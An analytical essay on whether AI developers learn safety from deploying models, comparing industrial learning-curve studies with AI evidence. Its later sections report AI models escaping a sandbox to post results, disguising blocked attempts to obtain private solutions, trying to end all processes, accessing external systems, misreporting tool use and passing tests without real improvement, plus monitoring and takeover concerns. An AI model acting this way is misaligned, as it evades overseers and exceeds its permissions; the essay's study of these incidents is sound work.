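Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment and the ships' quality, which earlier studies had lacked. Thompson found that new equipment explained much of the productivity gain previously credited to experience, and that part of the gain came from lower quality. The shipbuilders probably did learn something, but buying cranes and building less carefully also reduce the hours needed per ship. Similarly, an AI developer that gets through its safety tests faster with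 each release could be getting better at testing, buying more computing power or testing less thoroughly.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used all American war production as a natural experiment. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw the factories, issued new contract criteria that put speed of delivery first and did not mention price. Falling costs are therefore unlikely to have driven demand. Output also rose steeply, leveled off and fell, so experience did not accumulate at a steady rate over time.

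Ford's production of an armored car shows why this helps. Monthly production peaked at 400 cars in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling. This suggests the savings came from accumulated experience and not from running at full speed. An earlier study of the B-17 bomber, however, found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing's Seattle plant cut production.

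Lafond and colleagues estimated the effect of experience in three datasets, with and without allowing for outside progress. The table converts their estimates into the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative output.

| Wartime data | Fall per doubling, ignoring outside progress | Fall per doubling, allowing for it | Share of the total fall due to outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
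| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. The result for contract prices is the weakest of the three because the effect of experience disappears if each branch had its own rate of outside progress. However, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original one. They also had to guess how much experience factories had before the war. Under other plausible guesses, outside progress often had a larger role, though no more than about 70 percent.

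Even the half attributed to experience may not all be learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues could not separate what workers learned on the job from other things that grew with a product's output, such as research on that product. The same problem would arise for an AI developer that used income from users to pay safety researchers, although an investor could fund them without any release.

### What a car plant learned, and where it kept it

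Levitt and colleagues studied how learning works by following nearly 200,000 cars through one plant of a large manufacturer. The plant had just redesigned its car and reorganized its assembly line, so it was almost starting afresh. Its computers recorded problems at several hundred steps in each car's assembly.

In August, when regular production began, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Every tenfold increase in cumulative production roughly halved the number of defects. Two of the explanations that weaken the wartime evidence don't apply here. The plant's equipment hardly changed during the year, and when the researchers controlled for the passage of time, the estimated effect of experience got slightly stronger.

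The company also inspected 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars in detail each day, and the scores from these audits improved by about 70 percent within ten weeks. The most serious defects, such as headlights that didn't turn on, declined fastest. This suggests that the drop in reported defects wasn't just a result of workers growing tired of reporting them. An AI developer that counts only the incidents its own staff report has no similar audit to show whether incidents have declined or staff are just reporting fewer of them.

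The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Workers on the second shift had spent one week watching the first, yet from the start they made slightly fewer defects than the first shift did. Both shifts also had trouble with the same assembly steps. Much of what the plant had learned must therefore have been in its tools and procedures rather than in what the first shift's workers knew.

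Levitt and colleagues describe one way that workers' knowledge led to changes in the plant. Workers wrote problems with the production process on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers visited each team and fixed what they could at a reasonable cost. In the final version of the study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) concluded that workers were an important channel for learning even though they did not retain most of the knowledge. Making cars exposed problems, but the plant improved because people noticed them and reported them to someone who could change the line.

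This is a good model of what iterative deployment would have to look like to work, but it depends on conditions that AI developers may not meet. Every car had dozens of defects, so the workers had plenty to write down, whereas the worst failures of AI models are rare. The company also paid for many of the mistakes itself. Each additional defect in a car was associated with about 48 cents more in warranty claims within the year.

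The plant's experience with one car did not fully carry over to the next. Seventeen weeks into production, the plant began building a second model on the same platform, with a similar frame and engine. The new model started with far more defects than the first one had by then and took four weeks to catch up. A third version, introduced in March, still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as the other two. Its introduction also seems to have drawn attention away from the first model, whose defects rose by almost 30 percent for a time. If AI safety works in the same way, each release could temporarily make a developer worse at managing the models it already has.

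### When experience wears off

The standard learning curve assumes that experience is never lost. Benkard tested this assumption on the L-1011 TriStar, a passenger jet that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Labor per plane followed the usual curve for the first 112 planes, and the 112th took about one-sixth as much labor as the first. Labor per plane then rose, and it was still rising in early 1980, when Lockheed had built about 180 planes.

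A strike in 1977 could not explain the increase, since most of the increase came later. Benkard concluded that Lockheed was losing experience. Demand for airliners was so unstable that the company's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. It laid off workers when output fell and often couldn't rehire them when production recovered. A union agreement added to this loss by letting senior workers claim better positions as they opened up, so a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs.

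Benkard replaced cumulative output with a measure of experience that shrinks each month unless the company builds more planes:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

Benkard estimated that a company keeps 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, so only 61 percent survives a year (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61). If output is steady, experience stops growing once it reaches 25 times monthly output. If the company then halves its monthly output, its experience will eventually fall by half. By Benkard's estimates of the learning rate, each plane would then need 54 to 67 percent more labor.

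The rest of the increase came from a new version of the plane, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience of building one version carried over to the other, and considered this an upper limit for aircraft that differed more. A new AI model can differ from its predecessor much more than these two versions did from each other, so less experience may carry over.

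The evidence of forgetting is weaker in other industries. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival data to reexamine claims that wartime shipyards quickly lost their experience. He found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly zero. For the car plant, Levitt and colleagues estimated that 3 to 7 percent of accumulated experience disappeared each week, even faster than at Lockheed. But a model with forgetting fit the data barely better than one without it, and worker absences had only a small effect on the number of defects.

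Lockheed also seems to have relied more on its workers' own knowledge than the car manufacturer did. An aircraft worker might spend four weeks on a single assembly, and much of the skill was lost when the worker left, while the car manufacturer had built what it learned into the production line. A developer whose safety knowledge is mostly held by a few experts is more like Lockheed. Once those people left, its past releases would be weak evidence of its present capacity.

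### Hospitals

The closest parallel to the question about AI developers comes from medicine. In 1979 the health economist Harold Luft and colleagues reported that hospitals that performed more of a given operation tended to have better results. They borrowed from industry the idea of a learning curve, in which results improve with experience, but they also saw that cause and effect might run the other way, because patients can choose a hospital for its reputation.

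Luft, Hunt and Maerki (1987) called the two explanations "practice makes perfect" and "selective referral", and researchers still use those names. In selective referral, doctors send patients to the hospitals that already have the best results. For AI, the first explanation corresponds to learning from deployment, and the second to good developers attracting more use.

Early attempts to separate the two explanations gave mixed answers. According to a literature review quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?*, Luft estimated in 1980 that results affected patient numbers more than patient numbers affected results, while a 1988 study found strong effects in both directions. The 1987 paper likewise concluded that both explanations were valid and that their importance varied by condition. These studies relied on statistical models of hospitals' and patients' choices,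 so their answers depended on the models' assumptions.

Hospital closures offered a better test. When a hospital stops performing cancer surgery, its patients go elsewhere, so the remaining hospitals get busier for reasons unrelated to their own performance. In *Estimating returns to hospital volume*, Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström studied closures and openings of entire cancer clinics in Sweden, using records of more than 100,000 episodes of advanced cancer surgery. They found that performing more operations substantially improved patients' survival, and further analyses pointed to learning by doing as a reason. According to SNS's *The volume outcome relationship in healthcare* (2020), a summary of the research for Swedish policymakers, the closures took place between 1998 and 2007 and sharply increased the number of operations at the remaining hospitals.

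Besides adding patients, a closure may bring a hospital surgeons from the closed clinic, and the new patients may be healthier or sicker than the old ones. A busier hospital can also afford specialized staff and equipment, which would help its patients even if no surgeon improved with practice. But selective referral can hardly explain the result, because the extra patients did not come in response to the hospital's success.

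Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, studied 16 hospitals that had adopted the same new technique for heart surgery, which let surgeons operate through a small incision instead of opening the breastbone. They measured learning by how long 660 operations took. Operations got shorter as the hospitals gained experience, but some hospitals improved much faster than others, even after allowing for differences between patients.

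The researchers looked closely at a fast hospital and a slow one. The fast hospital kept the same team together for its early operations and had its members discuss the cases, while the slow one changed the team's membership early on. These differences were more obvious than any difference between the surgeons. A comparison of two hospitals can't prove that the way they managed their teams explains the gap in speed, and a shorter operation is not always safer. Still, the finding agrees with an observation from the wartime shipyards, where the speed of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard.

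At the 16 hospitals, each operation was a chance to learn, but a hospital's routines determined how many of those chances it used. A regulator that judged developers by how many models they had released would overlook this kind of difference.

### Exporting: good firms go first and still learn

Exporting resembles public deployment more than shipbuilding does, because exporters expose their products to new and demanding customers. Exporters are usually more productive than other firms in their industry, and governments have long subsidized exports partly in the hope that firms learn from foreign buyers.

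In the 1990s economists began to doubt that firms learned much from exporting. Sofronis Clerides, Saul Lach and James Tybout (1998) followed firms in Colombia, Mexico and Morocco and found that the efficient ones became exporters, but that in most industries exporting did not then reduce their costs. Andrew Bernard and Bradford Jensen (1999) similarly found that successful American plants became exporters, and that their productivity afterward grew no faster than that of other plants, although they were more likely to survive.

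In *Exporting and Firm Performance*, Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017) were the first to assign the opportunity to export at random. They worked with small rug makers in Egypt and an intermediary that found buyers in rich countries. A lottery gave some of the firms the chance to fill export orders, and the rest carried on as usual.

The firms with access to export orders earned 16 to 26 percent higher profits than the others, and their rugs were much better. But they produced less per hour, since a finer rug takes longer to weave. A researcher who measured only output per hour would have concluded that exporting had made the firms worse.

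The weavers might have made better rugs because they had learned how, or because they had always known how and now had customers who would pay for them. To find out which, the researchers asked firms in both groups to make the same domestic rug, with the same materials on the same loom. The exporters' rugs were better and took no longer to make. Their quality had also risen gradually as they filled more orders, as one would expect from learning, and had improved most in the respects that buyers and the intermediary had discussed with them.

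The Egyptian result is compatible with the earlier studies' findings on selection, because selection and learning can both be present. The firms were also very different. The Egyptian experiment covered only firms that needed help to start exporting, and a weaver with a few looms and a patient intermediary had a great deal to learn from foreign customers. A Colombian factory that was already good enough to find such customers may have had little left to learn from them.

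The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If researchers showed that the developers with the best safety practices already had them before their first release, that would prove selection, and OpenAI could no longer cite those practices as evidence that developers learn from deployment. It would not rule out that those developers also learned something from deployment.

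## When experience fails to teach safety

The Egyptian weavers could learn from exporting because flaws in a rug are easy to see, buyers told them what to change, a bad rug cost little, and the next rug was much like the last. An AI developer needs similar conditions to learn safety from use. Failures have to be frequent enough to notice, traceable to a cause, and survivable, and their lessons have to apply to the next model. Everyday faults, such as wrong answers to common questions, usually meet all four conditions, but a rare catastrophe may meet none of them.

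### Failures too rare to see

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n uses is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each use has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses drops to 5 percent when np is about 3. A developer that has seen no failures in n uses can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day would have about 300 failures a day.

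The same arithmetic supports public deployment, because a service that size could collect 3 million sessions in three days, and few test teams could imitate that many real users. If none of those sessions failed, the developer could expect at most about one failure a day.

But the rule holds only if the developer notices every failure. If it notices only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(nd). If 10,000 sessions appear clean but the developer notices only one failure in ten, the service could have 3,000 failures a day. The rule also requires uses to be independent, and often they are not. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people may try it the next day.

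Some dangers depend on the model itself, such as a harmful tendency learned in training. For these dangers, a million sessions with one model are closer to one trial than to a million. Ten releases without a catastrophe would not rule out a 26 percent chance of catastrophe at each release, because at that rate all ten would still pass safely about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

OpenAI plans to stack several safeguards, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do, so that all of them would have to fail before anything serious happened. Stacking also gives a developer more to learn from. If three independent safeguards each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, all three will miss only 1 in a million, but at least one will miss about 3 in 100. The developer could study those partial failures without waiting for harm, but it would have to treat them as failures and check that no single weakness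 could defeat all three safeguards.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat such events as warnings. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

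In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to plan a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose riskier options. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. A lower estimate might have made their choices reasonable, because it would mean they thought the equipment was tougher than expected.

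The best-known real case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had seen gas erode these seals on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected the records to show managers breaking the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Vaughan called the problem the normalization of deviance, in which an organization accepts a departure from what it once considered safe, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal.

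In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how engineers came to discount the warnings. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. When they saw unusually bad damage, they attributed it to circumstances unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, so indifference to safety does not explain its mistake.

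The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before the loss of Challenger. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record was compatible with a disaster risk as high as 12 percent per flight. NASA had declared the shuttle operational after four flights, which could rule out only a risk above about 50 percent per flight.

In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The engineers did not have enough data to prove the cold was dangerous, and after 24 safe returns, the burden of proof had fallen on the people who urged caution. Brundage fears the same will happen in AI.

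An organization may not learn a lasting lesson even from a disaster. NASA reformed its safety procedures after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more people after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit a wing. Foam had been coming loose for years. Vaughan reports that NASA's new safety office never got the direct authority that the Challenger commission had recommended, and that local safety offices still depended on money from the programs they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms.

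Security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted by Willison, argues that AI companies are normalizing deviance by treating unpredictable model outputs as reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that repeated satisfactory use can make people trust AI faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Neither source measures how often this happens. Still, a developer that treats each uneventful release as a reason to make the next one risks the same mistake. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 with a detector too weak to rely on could count as either a success or a near miss.

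### Do organizations learn from accidents?

An outright failure is harder to mistake for a success. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 space launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organizations that had failed were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

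When the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch but completed its mission, NASA hardly investigated. After loose foam led to the Columbia disaster the next year, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success. If AI developers are similar, they will learn little from a series of smooth releases and soon forget most of it.

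However, the usual way of measuring learning from failure can detect learning where none exists. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticizes studies that predict an organization's next outcome from its past successes and failures. Between two failures, the count of past successes rises while the count of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends, by definition, with a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. To offset this, the statistical model estimates that each past failure makes another less likely. Applied to random data, this method regularly found significant learning.

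They then used a method without this flaw on about 112,000 American liver transplants. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same center was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a usual risk of about 1 percent. This test covers only the next few operations, so it would miss a lesson that took months to put into practice. The result makes the figures of 89 and 34 percent much less certain, though it doesn't prove that the launch organizations learned nothing.

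Airlines provide some of the best evidence that organizations can learn from rare failures. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines with more past events later had lower event rates, after controlling for factors such as size, age and profitability. The effect was small. Each additional past event, with older events counting for less, was associated with 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. This study is also among those named in the critique of learning studies, so part of even this small effect may come from the method.

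Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, compared each airline with itself over time, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen explains that airlines learned when a near miss belonged to a category that they knew had caused accidents before.

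The remaining dangers are new kinds that nobody has a category for yet. Pilots had used a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach to a short runway in Burbank, California, without trouble until March 2000, when a Southwest Airlines plane went through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. New AI models may also fail in ways that have never caused an accident, and developers would then face the kind of danger that airlines failed to learn from.

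Near misses can also be hard to interpret. In one month, aircraft at Memphis came within three seconds of a possible collision 5 times in 16,433 encounters on the ground, nearly six times the rate at New York's Kennedy Airport. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have been better at handling aircraft close together. Similarly, a developer that blocks many dangerous requests may have excellent safeguards or be close to a serious failure.

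According to ScienceBlog, research on two decades of uncrewed NASA missions found that the agency was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

### Tracing failures to a cause

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more when their past accidents and incidents had varied causes. One executive told them about an airline that had two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led both the pilot and the workers to hurry. If it had seen only one of these accidents, it might simply have blamed the person involved.

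Each standard deviation of variety in causes reduced accidents and incidents by about 1.7 per 100,000 departures, a larger effect than that of the number of past events. But airlines with more varied causes had generally had more accidents and incidents (the correlation was 0.82), so the two effects are hard to separate. Experience with a particular cause made that cause less common later only in events that had a single cause. Many AI failures involve several causes, such as a model's training, the tools it can use and a user's instructions.

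Airlines also had more help tracing causes than AI developers can count on. A government board investigated their accidents, and the nine largest airlines averaged about 3 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, which gave investigators plenty of cases to study.

Unlike air-crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun a model on the same input and change one detail at a time. But they are losing another source of evidence, the reasoning that models write down while they work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

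Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, now spends more of its time investigating misbehavior. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain these incidents, investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, so the team is developing ways to read a model's internal activity directly. Without these methods, developers could see more failures as models improve but understand fewer of them.

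### Failures that allow no second attempt

Madsen and Desai could study 426 failed launches because the organizations responsible, and everyone else, were still there to learn from them. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently powerful AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, leaving nobody to learn from the failure.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disputes OpenAI's case for learning by deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, published it, but it gives its author's views rather than the institute's. OpenAI had written that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles." The MIRI author objects that theory and past observation are part of science too. For example, the last 50,000 years of history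 support the theory that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. Many large animals died out around the time humans reached their regions. We could test the theory further by building AI smarter than ourselves and competing with it, but "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway" if it would probably kill us.

This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which rejected relying on theory alone and also proposes testing dangerous models in secure settings. The historical example is also limited because the extinct animals did not create humans or influence what humans wanted, while developers have some influence over their models. The example shows that greater intelligence can be dangerous, but not how likely any particular model is to cause a disaster.

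The reply is more convincing about what trial and error requires. A developer can rely on trial and error only until a failure is too serious to recover from, so it has to recognize that point before reaching it. The failures it has already recovered from don't show how close that point is. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, though it calls this "not yet proven." The MIRI author points out that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve that problem before it can cause a global catastrophe.

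### Whether lessons apply to stronger models

OpenAI expects lessons from earlier AI systems to apply to later ones because it thinks AI will improve continuously. The MIRI author replies that forecasters use "continuous" to mean that progress follows an existing trend, and such progress can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s.

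Gradual change can also defeat a safeguard. Temperature varies continuously, but Challenger's earlier flights did not show that its seals would work at 36°F. With AI, humans could lose the ability to check a model's work. The MIRI author quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company's techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they depended on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Continuous progress therefore helps only if developers notice that a safeguard is weakening and have time to replace it.

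Some findings support OpenAI's optimism. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude trained models to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude improved the models' scores on the tests for all ten without making the models less capable. If deployment reveals a failure and the developer can build a good test for it, AI may be able to find a remedy quickly.

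Better scores do not always mean safer models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), researchers at Anthropic trained models on cases similar to a test for harmful behavior. The models behaved better on that test but not in separate audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much. NASA's engineers had a similar problem when they protected the seals with heat-resistant putty and took each safe return as a sign that the repair had worked.

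The same researchers had more success when they trained models to explain why some actions were better than others. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also worked. These methods improved behavior even in situations very different from the training material. But deployment mostly supplies examples of particular failures, and training directly on them can be a poor way to prevent different ones. To learn from these examples, developers have to work out the general principle and teach that.

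In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This evidence concerns one model in different situations, not a model and its successor. But if a correction doesn't work reliably across one model's uses, developers have less reason to trust it on a stronger model. Their tests, monitoring and incident procedures may carry over better, because they don't depend on a model generalizing from its training.

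In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The evidence supports OpenAI's view for failures that developers can define, measure and survive. It gives much less reason to expect that experience with weaker models will prevent an unfamiliar and irreversible failure in a stronger one.

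### When use changes the next model

Deployment can also change later models without anyone at the developer learning anything. Users may post a model's useful answers online, and developers may collect them as training data for the next model. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, tested this process on planning puzzles. They gave a small language model 1,000 tasks in each of three domains, kept only the correct solutions, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the models solved about three times as many tasks as the original in two of the domains and about five times as many in the third. The models also found much longer solutions than the original had.

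The researchers proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded outputs more likely. If an output gets a reward of 1 when people keep it and 0 when they discard it, the discarded outputs contribute nothing to the training, and the kept ones push the model in the same direction as ordinary training on them would. Users' choices therefore act as a reward, even though nobody designed them to.

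In the experiment, a reliable program decided which solutions to keep, but the public is less predictable. If people mostly share answers that flatter them or sound confident, later models could become more flattering or confident, which could work against their safety training. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such biases could build up over successive models, but their experiment did not test for harmful biases.

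A later model might therefore behave better or worse depending on whether users shared good or bad answers, while the developer's safety capacity stayed the same.

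## What AI developers have learned from use of their models

A few cases are documented well enough to trace from the first failure to a change in practice. Readers can use them to check OpenAI's five premises: that use reveals failures tests miss, that the developer notices and understands those failures, that the lessons become lasting practice, that the practice works on stronger models, and that the developer had no safer way to learn.

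### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but this one often kept trying. In July OpenAI described two of the failures that followed, which its existing tests had missed.

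In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on an internal messaging service. Entrants to the public benchmark it was working on were asked to post their results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its environment and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credit it. So even internal deployment can have effects outside the company that the company can't reverse.

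In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that evaluated one action at a time were a poor defense.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of the model's work. It also built a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

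This is good evidence for the second and third premises, because OpenAI noticed the failures and built lasting tests and monitoring in response. It is weaker evidence for the first premise, because the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, although OpenAI presents it as a discovery from internal use. OpenAI's earlier tests were too short for a model that works for hours or days, and longer tests might have exposed the same problem.

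In one of the low-severity cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people tend to judge near misses like this one as if they were successes. The damage might have been small even if the command had finished, but the lack of damage when it timed out doesn't prove that.

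A related failure came to light in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. The incident suggests that OpenAI had not yet applied what it knew about containing models to all of its research. It doesn't show that the monitor described in July had failed, because this may have been a different model and it was under test.

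Whatever OpenAI learned from these incidents, it learned before the public had access to the model. Given the fifth premise, the incidents are a reason to start with internal use, and OpenAI recommends starting with limited access.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

The clearest case of deployment adding to safety capacity is a testing method that OpenAI built from its records of past use and described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this, and removes identifying information. It cuts off each conversation after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Other AI models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds. OpenAI uses these counts to forecast how often the new model will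 misbehave in the known ways, and can check the forecast by repeating the count on real conversations after the release.

The method's main advantage is realism, since a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 guess where conversations came from, the model identified almost all the standard tests as tests. It labeled only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests.

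*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested its simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the method predicted error trends correctly 92 percent of the time, but that figure covers only types of prohibited content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 54 percent of the same cases. When the researchers included other misbehavior, such as lying about the use of tools, the simulation's accuracy on changes of that size was 84 percent.

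The simulation also estimates how common each kind of misbehavior will be. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

A harder test compares the simulation with the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. However, the no-change assumption is always wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group.

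The researchers' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have exposed it before release. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error arose because the simulation ran the model slightly differently from the real service. OpenAI has since dealt with what it thinks was the main cause.

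If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's conversations to predict GPT-5.4's behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the fourth premise for closely related models. Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how well the method would work if models' abilities changed suddenly. The method also can't be expected to measure misbehavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, including the rare disasters that matter most.

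OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, using records of 120,000 past tasks from its own staff's use, which it could collect without a public release. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict, so another AI model simulates the responses of files, websites and other tools. At first, a model asked to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real record only 11.6 percent of the time. Once the simulating model had the original records, the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5 percent, which is close to chance.

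The method gives good reason to think past deployment was useful, but it also weakens the case for releasing the next model to learn from it. A developer with good records of past use can find some of a model's faults before deciding whether to release it. The records need to be fairly recent, because people's use of AI changes.

### Whether public conversations would serve as well

A developer would not need its own users if anyone could run the same test with public data. OpenAI tried the test on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants had received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

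Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations to three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

Predictions from public data were much less accurate for misbehavior most closely tied to AI agents, such as misrepresenting finished work or inventing facts about it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors in six such categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is unsurprising because most WildChat conversations are short and hardly any involve long tasks with tools. Private records therefore seem most valuable for agents, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's July incidents.

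Real conversations may be little better than invented ones for ranking models by their general behavior. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge how models from four developers replied to WildChat prompts, and compared the results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of 55 comparisons. But both may mostly detect common faults, so their agreement doesn't show that either can measure rare and serious ones.

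WildChat came from deployment, but a developer that has never released anything can use it. OpenAI needed its own users' conversations to find out how accurate WildChat was, and a new developer can benefit from that finding too.

### Failures that users like

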